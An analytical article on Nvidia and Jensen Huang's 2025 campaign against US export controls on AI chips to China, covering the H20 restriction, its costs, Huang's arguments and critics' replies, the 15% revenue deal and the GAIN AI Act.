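# Nvidia and Jensen Huang's campaign against US export controls on AI chips to China

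## The chip rules before 2025 and the H20 licence requirement of April 2025

Nvidia is a Californian company that designs the leading chips for training and running artificial intelligence. Since October 2022 the United States government has used export controls to restrict which of those chips Nvidia may sell to China. Export controls are rules that forbid sending certain goods or technology to certain countries or users, or that require the government's permission first. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, has long opposed these controls. According to Fortune (2025), he complains that they encourage Chinese alternatives and freeze American companies out of the market. His opposition became a public campaign in 2025, after the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to fit within the earlier limits. Much of the later dispute concerns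 what those limits measured and how Nvidia designed around them.

### What the chips do, and why Washington limited them

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training a model means adjusting the weights until its output is good, and running the finished model is called inference. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does these calculations a few at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip Nvidia first sold for video games, does thousands at once. The largest models need more computation than one chip can supply, so developers link thousands of chips together, and the speed of the links also matters a great deal.

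Nvidia's lead comes partly from its software. Programmers write code for its chips with a system called CUDA, and moving that code to another company's chips takes work. On NVIDIA's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), the finance chief, Colette Kress, credited CUDA and related tools with a fourfold gain in the inference performance of existing chips over two years. Nvidia also sells the networking equipment that connects its chips, which brought in $5 billion that quarter.

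The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, gave the government's reasons for restricting sales in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning, to design and test weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones, and to monitor its own citizens. It also pointed to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of removing the barriers between civilian and defence industry. Such a policy makes it hard for a seller to tell which buyers are military, and BIS set its limit by chip performance and applied it to all of China.

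### October 2022: arithmetic and links

The 2022 rule applied only to chips that met two thresholds. The chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. It also had to score 4,800 or more on computing power, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. BIS gave the example of a chip that reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or with 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by their length puts both kinds of arithmetic on one scale.

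Companies now needed an export licence, or government permission, to send such a chip to China. The government can refuse a licence, delay it or attach conditions. BIS said it would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", so for Nvidia's best chips the licence requirement worked much like a ban. The same rule separately controlled items bound for a supercomputer in China, and that control became important in 2025.

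The 2022 rule affected Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, according to the company's quarterly report of 28 May 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025). Nvidia responded with versions for China, the A800 and H800. The rule applied only to chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing performance and the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia could legally sell chips that stayed below one of them. *U.S. Comprehensive Upgrade of Its Controls on Semiconductor Exports to China* (2023), a note by the law firm Simpson Thacher, describes how Nvidia slowed the links and left peak processing performance unchanged. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, judged the A800 and H800 to perform almost identically to the originals in real AI work, and wrote that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of the two Chinese versions to China.

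### October 2023: arithmetic and density

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the test a year later. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the bureau believed the Chinese versions offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped link speed as a criterion, kept the computing score under the name "total processing performance", and added a second measure, performance density, defined as that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

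The density measure is meant to stop Chinese companies that cannot buy strong chips from buying a larger number of weaker ones instead. BIS could have lowered the computing threshold, but CSET points out that this alone would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and gaming cards, which the government did not want to control. High density indicates modern design and manufacturing, so it distinguishes a small new chip from a large old one.

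For data-centre chips the thresholds work as follows.

| Treatment for export to China | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Full licence, normally refused | 4,800 or more | any |
| Full licence, normally refused | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Advance notice to BIS | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Advance notice to BIS | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

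For a chip in the "advance notice" rows, the exporter notifies BIS, which has 25 days to decide whether the sale may go ahead. *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this category a "gray zone" and describes it as aimed largely at chips like the A800 and H800.

The 2022 rule had covered China and Macau. BIS's new rule added 43 countries and also applied to Chinese companies abroad. According to CSET, BIS would probably refuse a licence to sell an H100 to a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, probably approve a sale to a French cloud company's Saudi subsidiary, and decide case by case on a sale to a German subsidiary of China's Tencent.

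The A800 and H800 now needed licences, as did several other Nvidia products. Nvidia responded with the H20, this time reducing computing speed but keeping the memory and links fast. BIS had stopped counting link speed, and neither of its rules had limited memory speed. The H20 performs about 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Its processor measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density, the score per square millimetre, is about 2.9, just under the 3.2 threshold. Exporting the H20 therefore required neither a licence nor notice to BIS.

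The table compares the H20 with Nvidia's stronger chips. The H20, H100 and H200 are from the Hopper generation, and the B200 is from the next one, Blackwell. The figures are Nvidia's ratings for the server versions, rounded.

| Chip | Computing performance (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 |
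| H100 | 990 | 80 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 990 | 141 | 4.8 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 180–192 | 8 |

The H20 is far slower than the H100 at arithmetic. The analyst Richard Windsor, quoted by Mobile World Live, put its throughput at about 14% of that of Nvidia's high-end chip, close to the ratio in the table. The gap matters most in training, where a chip processes large batches of text together and uses each weight many times after fetching it from memory, so arithmetic speed limits how fast it can work. A developer needs nearly seven H20s to match the arithmetic throughput of one H100.

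In inference, the speed of a chip's memory can matter more than its computing power. A chatbot generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip must read the model's weights from memory for each token. If the weights fill 70 gigabytes, an H100 can read them all about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times. For a single user, the H20 can therefore, in principle, answer slightly faster than the H100, which has almost seven times its computing power. The advantage shrinks when a data centre serves many users at once, because the chip then uses each weight it reads for many answers and computing power becomes the limit again.

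### The notice of 9 April 2025

Chinese demand for the H20 was rising in early 2025. Nellis and Freifeld of Reuters reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that Tencent, Alibaba and TikTok's parent, ByteDance, had increased their orders as interest grew in low-cost models from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek. They wrote that the H20 was slower than Nvidia's other chips at training but competitive with some of them at inference, which was fast becoming the larger part of the market.

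On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China. In a stock-market filing the following week, Nvidia said the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip matching its memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth, or a combination of the two (NVIDIA, 2025). It applied to exports to China, to other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in any of these countries. The government said it was concerned that buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. On 14 April officials added that the requirement would last for "the indefinite future".

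Washington was again measuring the speed of links between chips, which it had stopped doing in 2023, and now measured memory speed too. Nvidia had kept both fast in the H20. A Commerce Department spokesperson told Nellis and Freifeld that the requirement also covered the MI308 from Nvidia's rival AMD, and that the department was acting on the president's directive to safeguard "national and economic security".

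The supercomputer concern had some support, though it was thin. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank quoted by Nellis and Freifeld, favoured restricting the H20. It argued the same week that Tencent was running H20s at a site where it had trained a large model, and that this very likely broke the 2022 supercomputer control. It thought DeepSeek's training cluster probably did too. These were an advocate's inferences, and the government, at least in Nvidia's account of the notice, cited a risk but no actual case. The hardware argument is stronger. A chip with weak arithmetic and fast links is poorly suited to training on its own, but builders need fast links to make a great many such chips work together.

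Formally the government had required a licence, and nobody outside it knew whether it would grant any. Huang called the measure a ban. He told investors in May that Nvidia could not reduce the Hopper design any further to comply, so there would be no third round of the same game with that generation. (The government reopened the way for H20 sales that July.)

### What the requirement cost

In April NVIDIA forecast charges of up to about $5.5 billion for H20 inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves. The actual charge was lower, at $4.5 billion, because the company reused some of the materials.

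An inventory charge records a fall in the value of goods a company already holds. The company lists unsold chips on its balance sheet as an asset, valued at roughly what they cost to make. If it concludes that it cannot sell them, it lowers that value and immediately subtracts the difference from its profit. Nvidia's charge also included supplies that it had committed to buy but not yet received. These commitments are large because Nvidia places orders that it cannot cancel and sometimes waits more than twelve months for supplies.

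Kress said on the earnings call that the H20 had no market outside China, and that the government had allowed no grace period for selling the remaining stock. *Nvidia's chips are among the world's hottest commodities* (Sternlicht, 2025) reports that outside experts largely agreed about the lack of a market elsewhere. Matthew Bryson, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, said that customers with a free choice "would choose something better", and that a deep discount could reduce sales of Nvidia's better products.

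Lost sales are counted at the selling price and are not recorded as an expense. For the quarter that ended on 27 April, NVIDIA (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales made before the new requirement and a further $2.5 billion that it could not ship. Without the requirement, H20 revenue for the quarter would have been about $7.1 billion. Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion more in sales the next quarter.

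Adding the charge to the lost sales to get a total of $15 billion counts some of the damage twice. Suppose a batch of chips cost $40 to make and would have sold for $100. The company makes $60 if it sells the chips and loses $40 if they become worthless. The difference is $100, the price of the lost sale, which already includes the $40. Kress told analysts that the write-down reflected H20 orders Nvidia could no longer fill, so the charge and the lost sales do overlap, although Nvidia's figures do not show by how much.

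The charge explains most of the fall in Nvidia's gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods sold. Nvidia reported a margin of 61.0%, down from 73.5% the quarter before, on its "non-GAAP" basis, which leaves out items such as employee stock awards. The charge was $4,538 million, or 10.3% of the quarter's $44,062 million revenue. Adding 10.3 points back to 61.0% gives 71.3%, the margin Nvidia said it would have had without the charge.

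Nvidia kept growing despite the requirement. Revenue was 69% higher than a year earlier, net income was $18.8 billion, and the company forecast about $45 billion of revenue for the next quarter, even after accounting for $8 billion in lost revenue. But it warned investors in its quarterly report that it would later be "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market if it could not design a competitive chip that the US government would approve.

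### The end of the AI diffusion rule

While it tightened the limits on China, the Trump administration dropped a much broader rule that Nvidia disliked. The Biden administration had published this AI diffusion rule on 15 January 2025, in its last week. The rule sorted countries into three tiers of access to AI chips and would have required licences worldwide for Nvidia's most popular data-centre products, including the H200 and the Blackwell-based GB200. Companies had 120 days, until mid-May, to comply. That month the government announced that it would rescind the rule and write a replacement.

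Nvidia objected that the rule would have put most countries in the second tier and created a "complex and burdensome scheme for licensing approvals". It also argued that such broad controls lead customers well beyond China to design products without American chips, and that some foreign governments had already encouraged buyers to choose its competitors.

Huang told investors on 28 May that it was "really terrific" to see the rule gone, and he credited Trump with wanting the world to build on American technology. On the same call he criticised the Trump administration's H20 restriction. The Standard's *Nvidia discloses more China risks but CEO praises Trump* noted that Nvidia was more guarded in its filing that day, which warned that the government had not yet issued a replacement and that a new rule might bring new restrictions on its products.

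## Huang's case against the controls in 2025, and the replies

Huang had started making his case in public three weeks before that call, and he continued until the end of the year in interviews, at trade shows and in Washington. Nvidia would profit from the sales he was arguing for. In September Brad Gerstner, a host of the BG2 podcast, told him that sceptics thought he simply wanted to sell more chips. Huang answered that wanting American industry to grow "doesn't make me wrong", according to a transcript by The Singju Post. That is a fair reply, and critics with interests of their own could make it too.

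The best known of them is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes with Chinese AI companies. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of copying American models through "distillation", training one model on the answers of a better one. Fewer chips in China would mean weaker rivals for Anthropic. But, as Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) points out, Amodei was also contradicting Nvidia, a major investor in his company.

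The fullest reply to Huang is the Senate testimony of David Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, a think tank. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) urged Congress to pass several bills that would tighten the controls.

### The $50 billion market

On 6 May 2025 Huang told CNBC that China would probably be "a $50 billion market in the next couple or three years", and that missing it would be a "tremendous loss" (Lim, *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang warns of a 'tremendous loss'*, 2025). Two weeks later, at the Computex trade show in Taipei, he told journalists that the whole market would probably reach that size "next year", which he called "my guess" (partial transcript in Tom's Hardware, *Export control was a failure*, 2025). In an interview from the same week, he spoke of the market in the present tense, as "about $50 billion a year", or as much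 as Boeing (Stratechery, *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls*, 2025). On NVIDIA's earnings call of 28 May, the $50 billion market was described as "effectively closed to US industry".

Kress put it more carefully on that call. She said Nvidia believed the Chinese market for AI accelerators (chips built for AI work) would grow to nearly $50 billion. The figure is therefore a forecast of what all suppliers, including Chinese ones, might sell in a future year. It is larger than anything Nvidia itself stood to lose in a year, and Nvidia did not explain how it arrived at the number.

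A $50 billion market is plausible. Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion of H20 sales in a single quarter, a rate of $32 billion a year. But Huang also claimed that Nvidia had only half of the market, which would be $25 billion. The difference might be explained if the share counts chips instead of dollars, or describes an earlier year, but Huang did not specify either.

He was even less precise about taxes. He told Stratechery that Nvidia had given up $15 billion of sales and "probably" $3 billion of taxes. The federal rate is 21% of profit, so a company pays $3 billion on about $14 billion of profit. Nvidia could not have earned that much on $15 billion of sales unless the chips cost almost nothing to make and sell.

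### Lost share and the charge of failure

Huang told journalists in Taipei on 21 May that "the export control was a failure." He cited the fall in Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from "nearly 95%" at the start of the Biden administration to "only 50%", with Chinese technology making up the rest. By October he put the share at zero (Ma 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*), though by then Beijing was also discouraging purchases.

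The 2022 rule aimed to limit the computing power available to China, which a seller's market share does not measure. Suppose that without controls China would have bought 95 units of computing from Nvidia and 5 from local firms. If controls cut Nvidia to 50 and local firms rise to 50, China still has 100 units and the policy has achieved nothing. If Nvidia falls to 30 and local firms rise to 30, China has 60 units, a cut of 40%. Nvidia's share is 50% in both cases. Huang also starts his comparison in January 2021, 21 months before the first of these chip rules, so he attributes to the controls any change in Nvidia's share during those months.

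As more direct evidence, Feith noted that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have described limited access to advanced chips as the main constraint on their plans, and that Chinese buyers go to great lengths to smuggle them. He cited an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. If local chips were good substitutes, few people would risk smuggling foreign ones. But smuggling on that scale also means that the controls stopped much less than they were written to stop, which is a different kind of failure from the one Huang described.

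Huang also argued that the controls gave Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to develop faster. Phenomenal World (2025) judged the restrictions at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Feith replied that China came to dominate or master solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles, drones and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, and that Beijing's drive for self-reliance predates the chip rules. His examples show that China does not need controls to motivate it, but controls could still add urgency. Chinese cloud companies, for instance, probably took more interest in Huawei's chips after losing access to Nvidia's.

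### Huawei's protected market

Huang also argued that keeping Nvidia out of China leaves Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, with no serious competitor there. "Shielding Chinese chipmakers from US competition only strengthens them abroad," he said on the May call. In December, he cited 5G equipment as a precedent in CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025). He said policy had left Huawei isolated in China, where it had "a billion phone users all to themselves". Huawei used that market to reach a large scale, he said, and then exported the technology to the countries of China's Belt and Road programme.

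The argument depends a good deal on how many chips Huawei can make. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. For 2026, Feith cited estimates by the Institute for Progress, the think tank that had favoured restricting the H20. It put American production at the equivalent, in computing power, of about 6.89 million Nvidia B300s (a Blackwell chip) and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000, or roughly 1% to 2% as much.

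Feith cited a chip-to-chip comparison by the Council on Foreign Relations, based on public data and company roadmaps. It showed that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, had been on sale for three months when he testified and lagged behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

Huang's answer to the quality gap was that China could use more chips. "If it doesn't work, use two chips," he said in Taipei, and if that fails, use four. China has cheap power and plenty of land, so it can afford a less efficient data centre. This is a good reply to a comparison of single chips, so the production estimates matter more. A country that needs five or more chips to do the work of one has to make a great many of them, and Huawei apparently cannot make enough.

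If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, its limit is manufacturing, and guaranteed customers bring it little extra business in the short run. Feith said American and Dutch restrictions since 2019 on the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, had kept China from the frontier of chipmaking. Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period, because secure orders and high prices would help pay for research and new factories. Lim cited a May 2025 Financial Times report that Huawei was already building a production line for advanced chips.

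Huang said at CSIS that China's semiconductor industry was doubling every year while the rest of the world's grew by 20% to 30%, so that it "doesn't take long to catch up". At those rates, Huawei would need about eight years to catch up if it started at 2% of American output. But 20% to 30% is far too low a growth rate for AI chips. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew 73% in the year to April 2025, and against that rate a Huawei that doubled its output annually would need about 27 years. Revenue is a rough proxy for computing power, and neither rate will hold for decades, but these figures give little support to Huang's claim that China would catch up soon.

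Mike Flynn made a related argument at the same Senate hearing on behalf of the Information Technology Industry Council, whose 80 member companies include chipmakers, cloud providers and AI labs. In *AI and the American Dream*, Flynn (2026) argued that foreign sales pay for American research, noting that buyers abroad accounted for about three-quarters of US semiconductor sales in 2023. He warned that when the United States imposes controls alone, foreign producers can "backfill" the market that American companies leave. He also urged Congress to leave technical limits to BIS rather than fix them in law for years at a time.

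Flynn's main example of backfilling was chipmaking equipment, which companies in allied countries sell to Chinese customers that American suppliers cannot serve. The argument is persuasive for equipment, and he and Feith both wanted allies to adopt matching controls. It applies poorly to AI chips in 2025 and 2026, because no foreign company could supply anything near what Nvidia had sold. Nvidia also kept growing despite the H20 charge and was not short of research money.

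### Whether sales keep China dependent

Huang's most developed argument was about software. He told Stratechery that having more chips in use attracts more developers, whose programs make the chips more useful and so increase sales. If Nvidia left China, he argued, developers there would build a rival platform, and China would export it. Asked whether dropping the AI diffusion rule had got American policy halfway to where he wanted it, he said it was more like 10%, and that China was the other 90%.

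He supported this with a figure that he stated in two ways. On the earnings call, he said that half of the world's AI researchers were "based there", in China. He told Stratechery that half "are Chinese", and that many of them work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's DeepMind. The difference matters because a Chinese researcher in San Francisco will probably keep using American hardware whatever Nvidia sells in China.

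The benefit to America would come largely from outside China. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on Nvidia chips and released it freely, and Huang said in Taipei that it now "runs incredibly well everywhere". A popular Chinese model gives buyers in Brazil or Indonesia a reason to choose the hardware developers have tuned it for, whether that is Nvidia's or Huawei's. The effect is real, but DeepSeek is an odd example for Huang, since it kept using Nvidia chips while the controls were in force.

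Feith doubted that China would stay dependent for long. Beijing fears reliance on foreign technology and intends to replace it whatever Washington sells, so in his view loosening the controls would not prevent a Chinese chip industry but "would subsidize it." It isn't obvious how sales of Nvidia chips would subsidise Nvidia's Chinese competitors. He may have meant that they would subsidise Chinese AI companies, which is a better argument. He pointed out that the American industry includes cloud services, models and applications as well as chips. A Chinese cloud company with plenty of Nvidia chips can train better models and compete with American cloud companies in other countries. That sale benefits Nvidia but may hurt Microsoft or Anthropic. Huang usually spoke of "American technology" as though Nvidia and those companies had the same interest.

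At Davos in January 2026, after Trump had decided to allow sales of the H200, Amodei called the decision "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) reported. He also questioned whether selling American chips abroad builds lasting influence, according to Analytics India Magazine (2026). In an essay that month, quoted in Burns's *Like selling nuclear weapons* (2026), he called chips and chipmaking tools "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI". Much of the dispute over dependence stems from a disagreement about whether advanced AI is something like a weapon. The nuclear comparison persuades only people who already accept that it is. Huang sees AI as infrastructure, like electricity or the internet, and thinks a country gains when others build on its infrastructure.

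### "Nanoseconds behind"

On the BG2 podcast in late September 2025, Huang ridiculed the belief that China was two or three years behind. "They're nanoseconds behind us," he said. In the Singju Post transcript, he says this right after mocking the beliefs that China could never build AI chips and that it could not manufacture, so a listener would reasonably take him to be talking about chips.

On 5 November he went further, telling the Financial Times at its AI conference in London that "China is going to win the AI race". Axios (2025), in *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"*, attributed the remark to frustration with growing calls for regulation in the United States. Huang complained that individual states there were considering new AI rules. That evening he posted a clarification on X that took back the prediction, quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says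 China is Going to Win AI Race*. He now applied "nanoseconds" to AI in general, saying that China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI" and that it was vital that America win "by racing ahead and winning developers worldwide".

Four weeks later, at CSIS, he joked that the November remark had made "a very good headline" and then gave a much more detailed assessment, going through what he called the five layers of AI.

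| Layer | Huang's assessment, 3 December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Energy | China has twice as much as the United States |
| Chips | The United States is "generations ahead" |
| Infrastructure | China builds much faster; an American AI data centre takes about three years |
| Models | The United States is about six months ahead at the frontier, but China is well ahead in open-source models |
| Applications | China's public is far more favourable to AI, so adoption may be faster |

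Huang warned against complacency about manufacturing, but the United States cannot be "generations ahead" in chips while China is only "nanoseconds behind". His December claim, "generations ahead", is close to what his critics say. Amodei told Bloomberg at Davos that the United States was "many years ahead" in chipmaking, according to Semafor. Feith's figures also suggest a large US lead.

### The Chinese military

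The government's original reason for the controls was military, but Huang said less about it than about markets. He told CNN in July 2025 that the Chinese military had enough computing power of its own and would not build on American chips, because Washington could cut off the supply at any time.

An army would indeed be foolish to design a missile around a part that its rival can stop selling. But a developer needs the chips for some months to train an AI model, and if sales stop later, the developer keeps the finished model and the chips already delivered. Feith also cited a Reuters report that two Chinese universities close to the People's Liberation Army had bought servers from Super Micro, a large Nvidia customer. The universities are separate from the army, but military-civil fusion makes that separation less clear, and both were already on an American trade blacklist for their military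 ties.

Huang's reasoning is also a problem for his argument about dependence. Alibaba and Tencent also know that Washington may stop the supply, as it did in April 2025. If that risk keeps the military away from American chips, it also gives Chinese companies a reason to prepare alternatives.

### How the claims fit together

Huang's claims about Chinese chips are also hard to reconcile with his aim of keeping Chinese customers dependent on Nvidia. If Chinese chips are nearly as good as Nvidia's, the sales look harmless because they add little to China's capability, but customers with a good alternative won't depend much on Nvidia. If Chinese chips are far behind, buyers will depend on Nvidia, but each sale adds a lot to what China can do. CUDA complicates this a little, because switching away from it costs money even when the other chip is just as fast. The problem remains, though, because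 companies as large as Alibaba and ByteDance can afford to switch.

The production estimates suggest how much Nvidia's sales could add to China's computing power. A B200 does about 2.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H200 and about 15 times as much as an H20. If the B300 is treated as roughly equal to the B200 on this measure, China would need some 140,000 to 360,000 H200s to match Huawei's entire estimated output for 2026. It would need between about 0.9 and 2.4 million H20s, the chip in dispute in 2025, though this comparison understates the H20's value for inference. Still, Huang had a stronger case for selling the H20 than he would have had for the H200. In Taipei he asked only for an end to the H20 ban, and some of the replies from 2026 concern a more powerful chip.

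Huang could make a consistent case by dropping his "nanoseconds" claim and keeping what he said at CSIS. He could argue that China is behind in chips now but will eventually catch up, so America should sell while it leads, leaving Chinese developers attached to its software when the gap closes. He would have to concede that the sales help China in the meantime, and whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how soon AI becomes decisive. Amodei wrote in January 2026, in a passage quoted by Quartz, that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away". If it arrives that soon, the computing power China gains in the next two years matters far more than which software its developers prefer in ten. Huang told Gerstner that it would be "a very long term race", and someone who believes that has reason to give the software more weight.

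## What the lobbying won, from July 2025 to January 2026

Three decisions favoured Nvidia in these months. The Trump administration agreed to license the H20 again, Congress omitted from the defence bill a measure that would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones, and Trump cleared the much stronger H200 for licensed sale. Hardly any sales followed in 2025, because Beijing had by then begun to discourage Chinese companies from buying.

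### The H20 and the 15% share

In July 2025, the administration signalled that it would license H20 exports to China, about three months after stopping them. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the Futurum Group, told Fortune (2025) that this was part of a trade truce with Beijing, which had been using its rare earth metals to pressure Washington. He saw the payment Washington added in August as an "opportunity to raise government revenue".

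Nvidia was to give the government 15% of its revenue from licensed H20 sales, and AMD the same share from its MI308 sales. Trump had asked for 20%, according to Maginative's *NVIDIA and AMD to Give U.S. 15% of China AI‑Chip Revenue*. He presented the deal as a personal bargain with Huang, whom he wanted "to pay us as a country something". He also called the H20 "obsolete". If the chip was obsolete, the April restriction had little purpose, and if it wasn't, paying the Treasury did nothing to make the sale safer. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, complained that the deal made American security principles look "negotiable for the right fee", as Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported.

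Lawyers and former officials raised two main objections. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law under which BIS issues licences, prohibits any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. Under the Constitution's Export Clause, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fortune (2025) that a 15% charge on sales was plainly a tax, whatever the government called it.

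The statutory objection is stronger for the H20. Dong (2026), who works for a legal advocacy group and wanted someone to sue, argued in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that the deal broke both the statute and the Constitution's Export Clause. But Dong conceded that H20s are made in and shipped from Taiwan, and that some court decisions suggest the clause covers only goods leaving American soil.

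The government never made the 15% share binding. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily that the licences did not state it as a condition. In late August Kress said officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but had published no regulation (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China*). Nvidia suggested that it might be able to export without paying if the policy did not become law (Asia Business Daily, *Nvidia Raises Concerns Over 15% China Sales Fee Lawsuit*). Meanwhile, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies.

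Washington began granting licences in August, but Nvidia sold so few H20s that there was almost no revenue to share with the government. Kress had thought sales might reach as much as $5 billion in the quarter to October if geopolitical problems eased. On Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), she reported about $50 million, roughly 1% of H20 sales in the quarter in which the government restricted the chip. A 15% share of $50 million is $7.5 million, compared with $750 million on sales of $5 billion. She said large orders "never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

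### Beijing's response

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, questioned Nvidia over whether H20s could be tracked or turned off remotely, according to Fortune (2025). Gordon traced the concern to discussions in the United States about putting back doors and kill switches into Nvidia's products to combat smuggling. Reason (2025) wrote that the Trump administration had also secretly placed tracking devices in some exports of advanced chips. Trackers in shipments are not evidence of kill switches in the chips themselves, however, and Nvidia strongly denied that its products contained any back doors.

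In August Bloomberg and the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials were pressing local companies, especially those with government ties, to stop buying Nvidia's chips. On 15 September China's antitrust regulator issued a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them the degraded products that American export controls required. The regulator said this broke the terms on which China had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company, in 2020.

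By the autumn, the American restriction was no longer what kept the H20 out of China. Huang could blame the April ban for making Chinese buyers wary, but the episode also fits Feith's view that Beijing would replace American chips anyway.

### The GAIN AI Act

Some members of Congress, meanwhile, pushed for tighter controls. In September 2025 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Members often attach other measures to the NDAA because it always passes.

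The amendment, which appears in the Congressional Record as the *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, set out what a chipmaker would have to certify before exporting an advanced chip to China or another country under an American arms embargo. The seller first had to publish a notice to American buyers giving the price and quantity of the planned sale. It then had to allow them at least 15 business days to ask for the chips on the same terms, and give preference to any who did. It also had to certify that

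- it had no backlog of American requests for that chip or a comparable one;
- it could not foresee the export causing a backlog or reducing production capacity for American buyers;
- it was not offering foreign buyers a better price or better terms.

BIS would have to deny any application without the certification. The same test applied to countries that the Director of National Intelligence judged were hosting, or intended to host, an embargoed country's military or intelligence facilities.

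The definition of an advanced chip included any data-centre chip with memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more, which covered the H20. In a non-binding passage, the sponsors also said that the government should deny licences for all chips scoring 4,800 or more, which would include the H200, with a score of about 15,800.

John Neuffer, the head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, asked congressional leaders to drop the measure. Neuffer (2025) argued that no company could honestly make the certification, because a single American expressing interest could hold up an export indefinitely. He added that the normal production time for made-to-order chips might count as a backlog. The amendment's text partly supports him. The first-refusal period could end after 15 business days, but the backlog test had no time limit, and the amendment left BIS to define a backlog. Neuffer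 also objected that sellers would have to publish confidential prices, which the notice did require.

He also warned that the restrictions would extend to more than 140 new countries. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an AI policy group, and the think tank American Compass replied in their own letter to senators that the act placed no restrictions on exports to partners and allies. Each side described a different part of the bill. The certification applied only to embargoed countries and the countries of concern, but the amendment also required an ordinary licence to export advanced chips to any country outside three listed groups.

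David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, urged Senate Republicans to remove the measure. According to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), the administration feared the measure would undermine a strategy of flooding world markets with American chips and conflict with its recent chip deals with China. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the bill would restrict even older chips that it considered no threat to national security.

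The Senate nevertheless passed its NDAA on 9 October by 77 votes to 20, with the GAIN AI Act in a package of amendments that leaders regarded as uncontroversial, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*. Warren said the act would keep small businesses and start-ups from having to "wait in line behind China's tech giants". The vote was on the whole defence bill, so it is weak evidence of how much support the act had.

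Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic also backed the measure, according to Business Recorder's November article *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025). Microsoft and Amazon are among Nvidia's largest customers, and they stood to gain from getting chips before Chinese buyers. investingLive (2025) reported that the cloud companies had a further motive, because a clause letting "trusted entities" export chips without a licence would make it easier for them to do business abroad. The September amendment contained no such clause.

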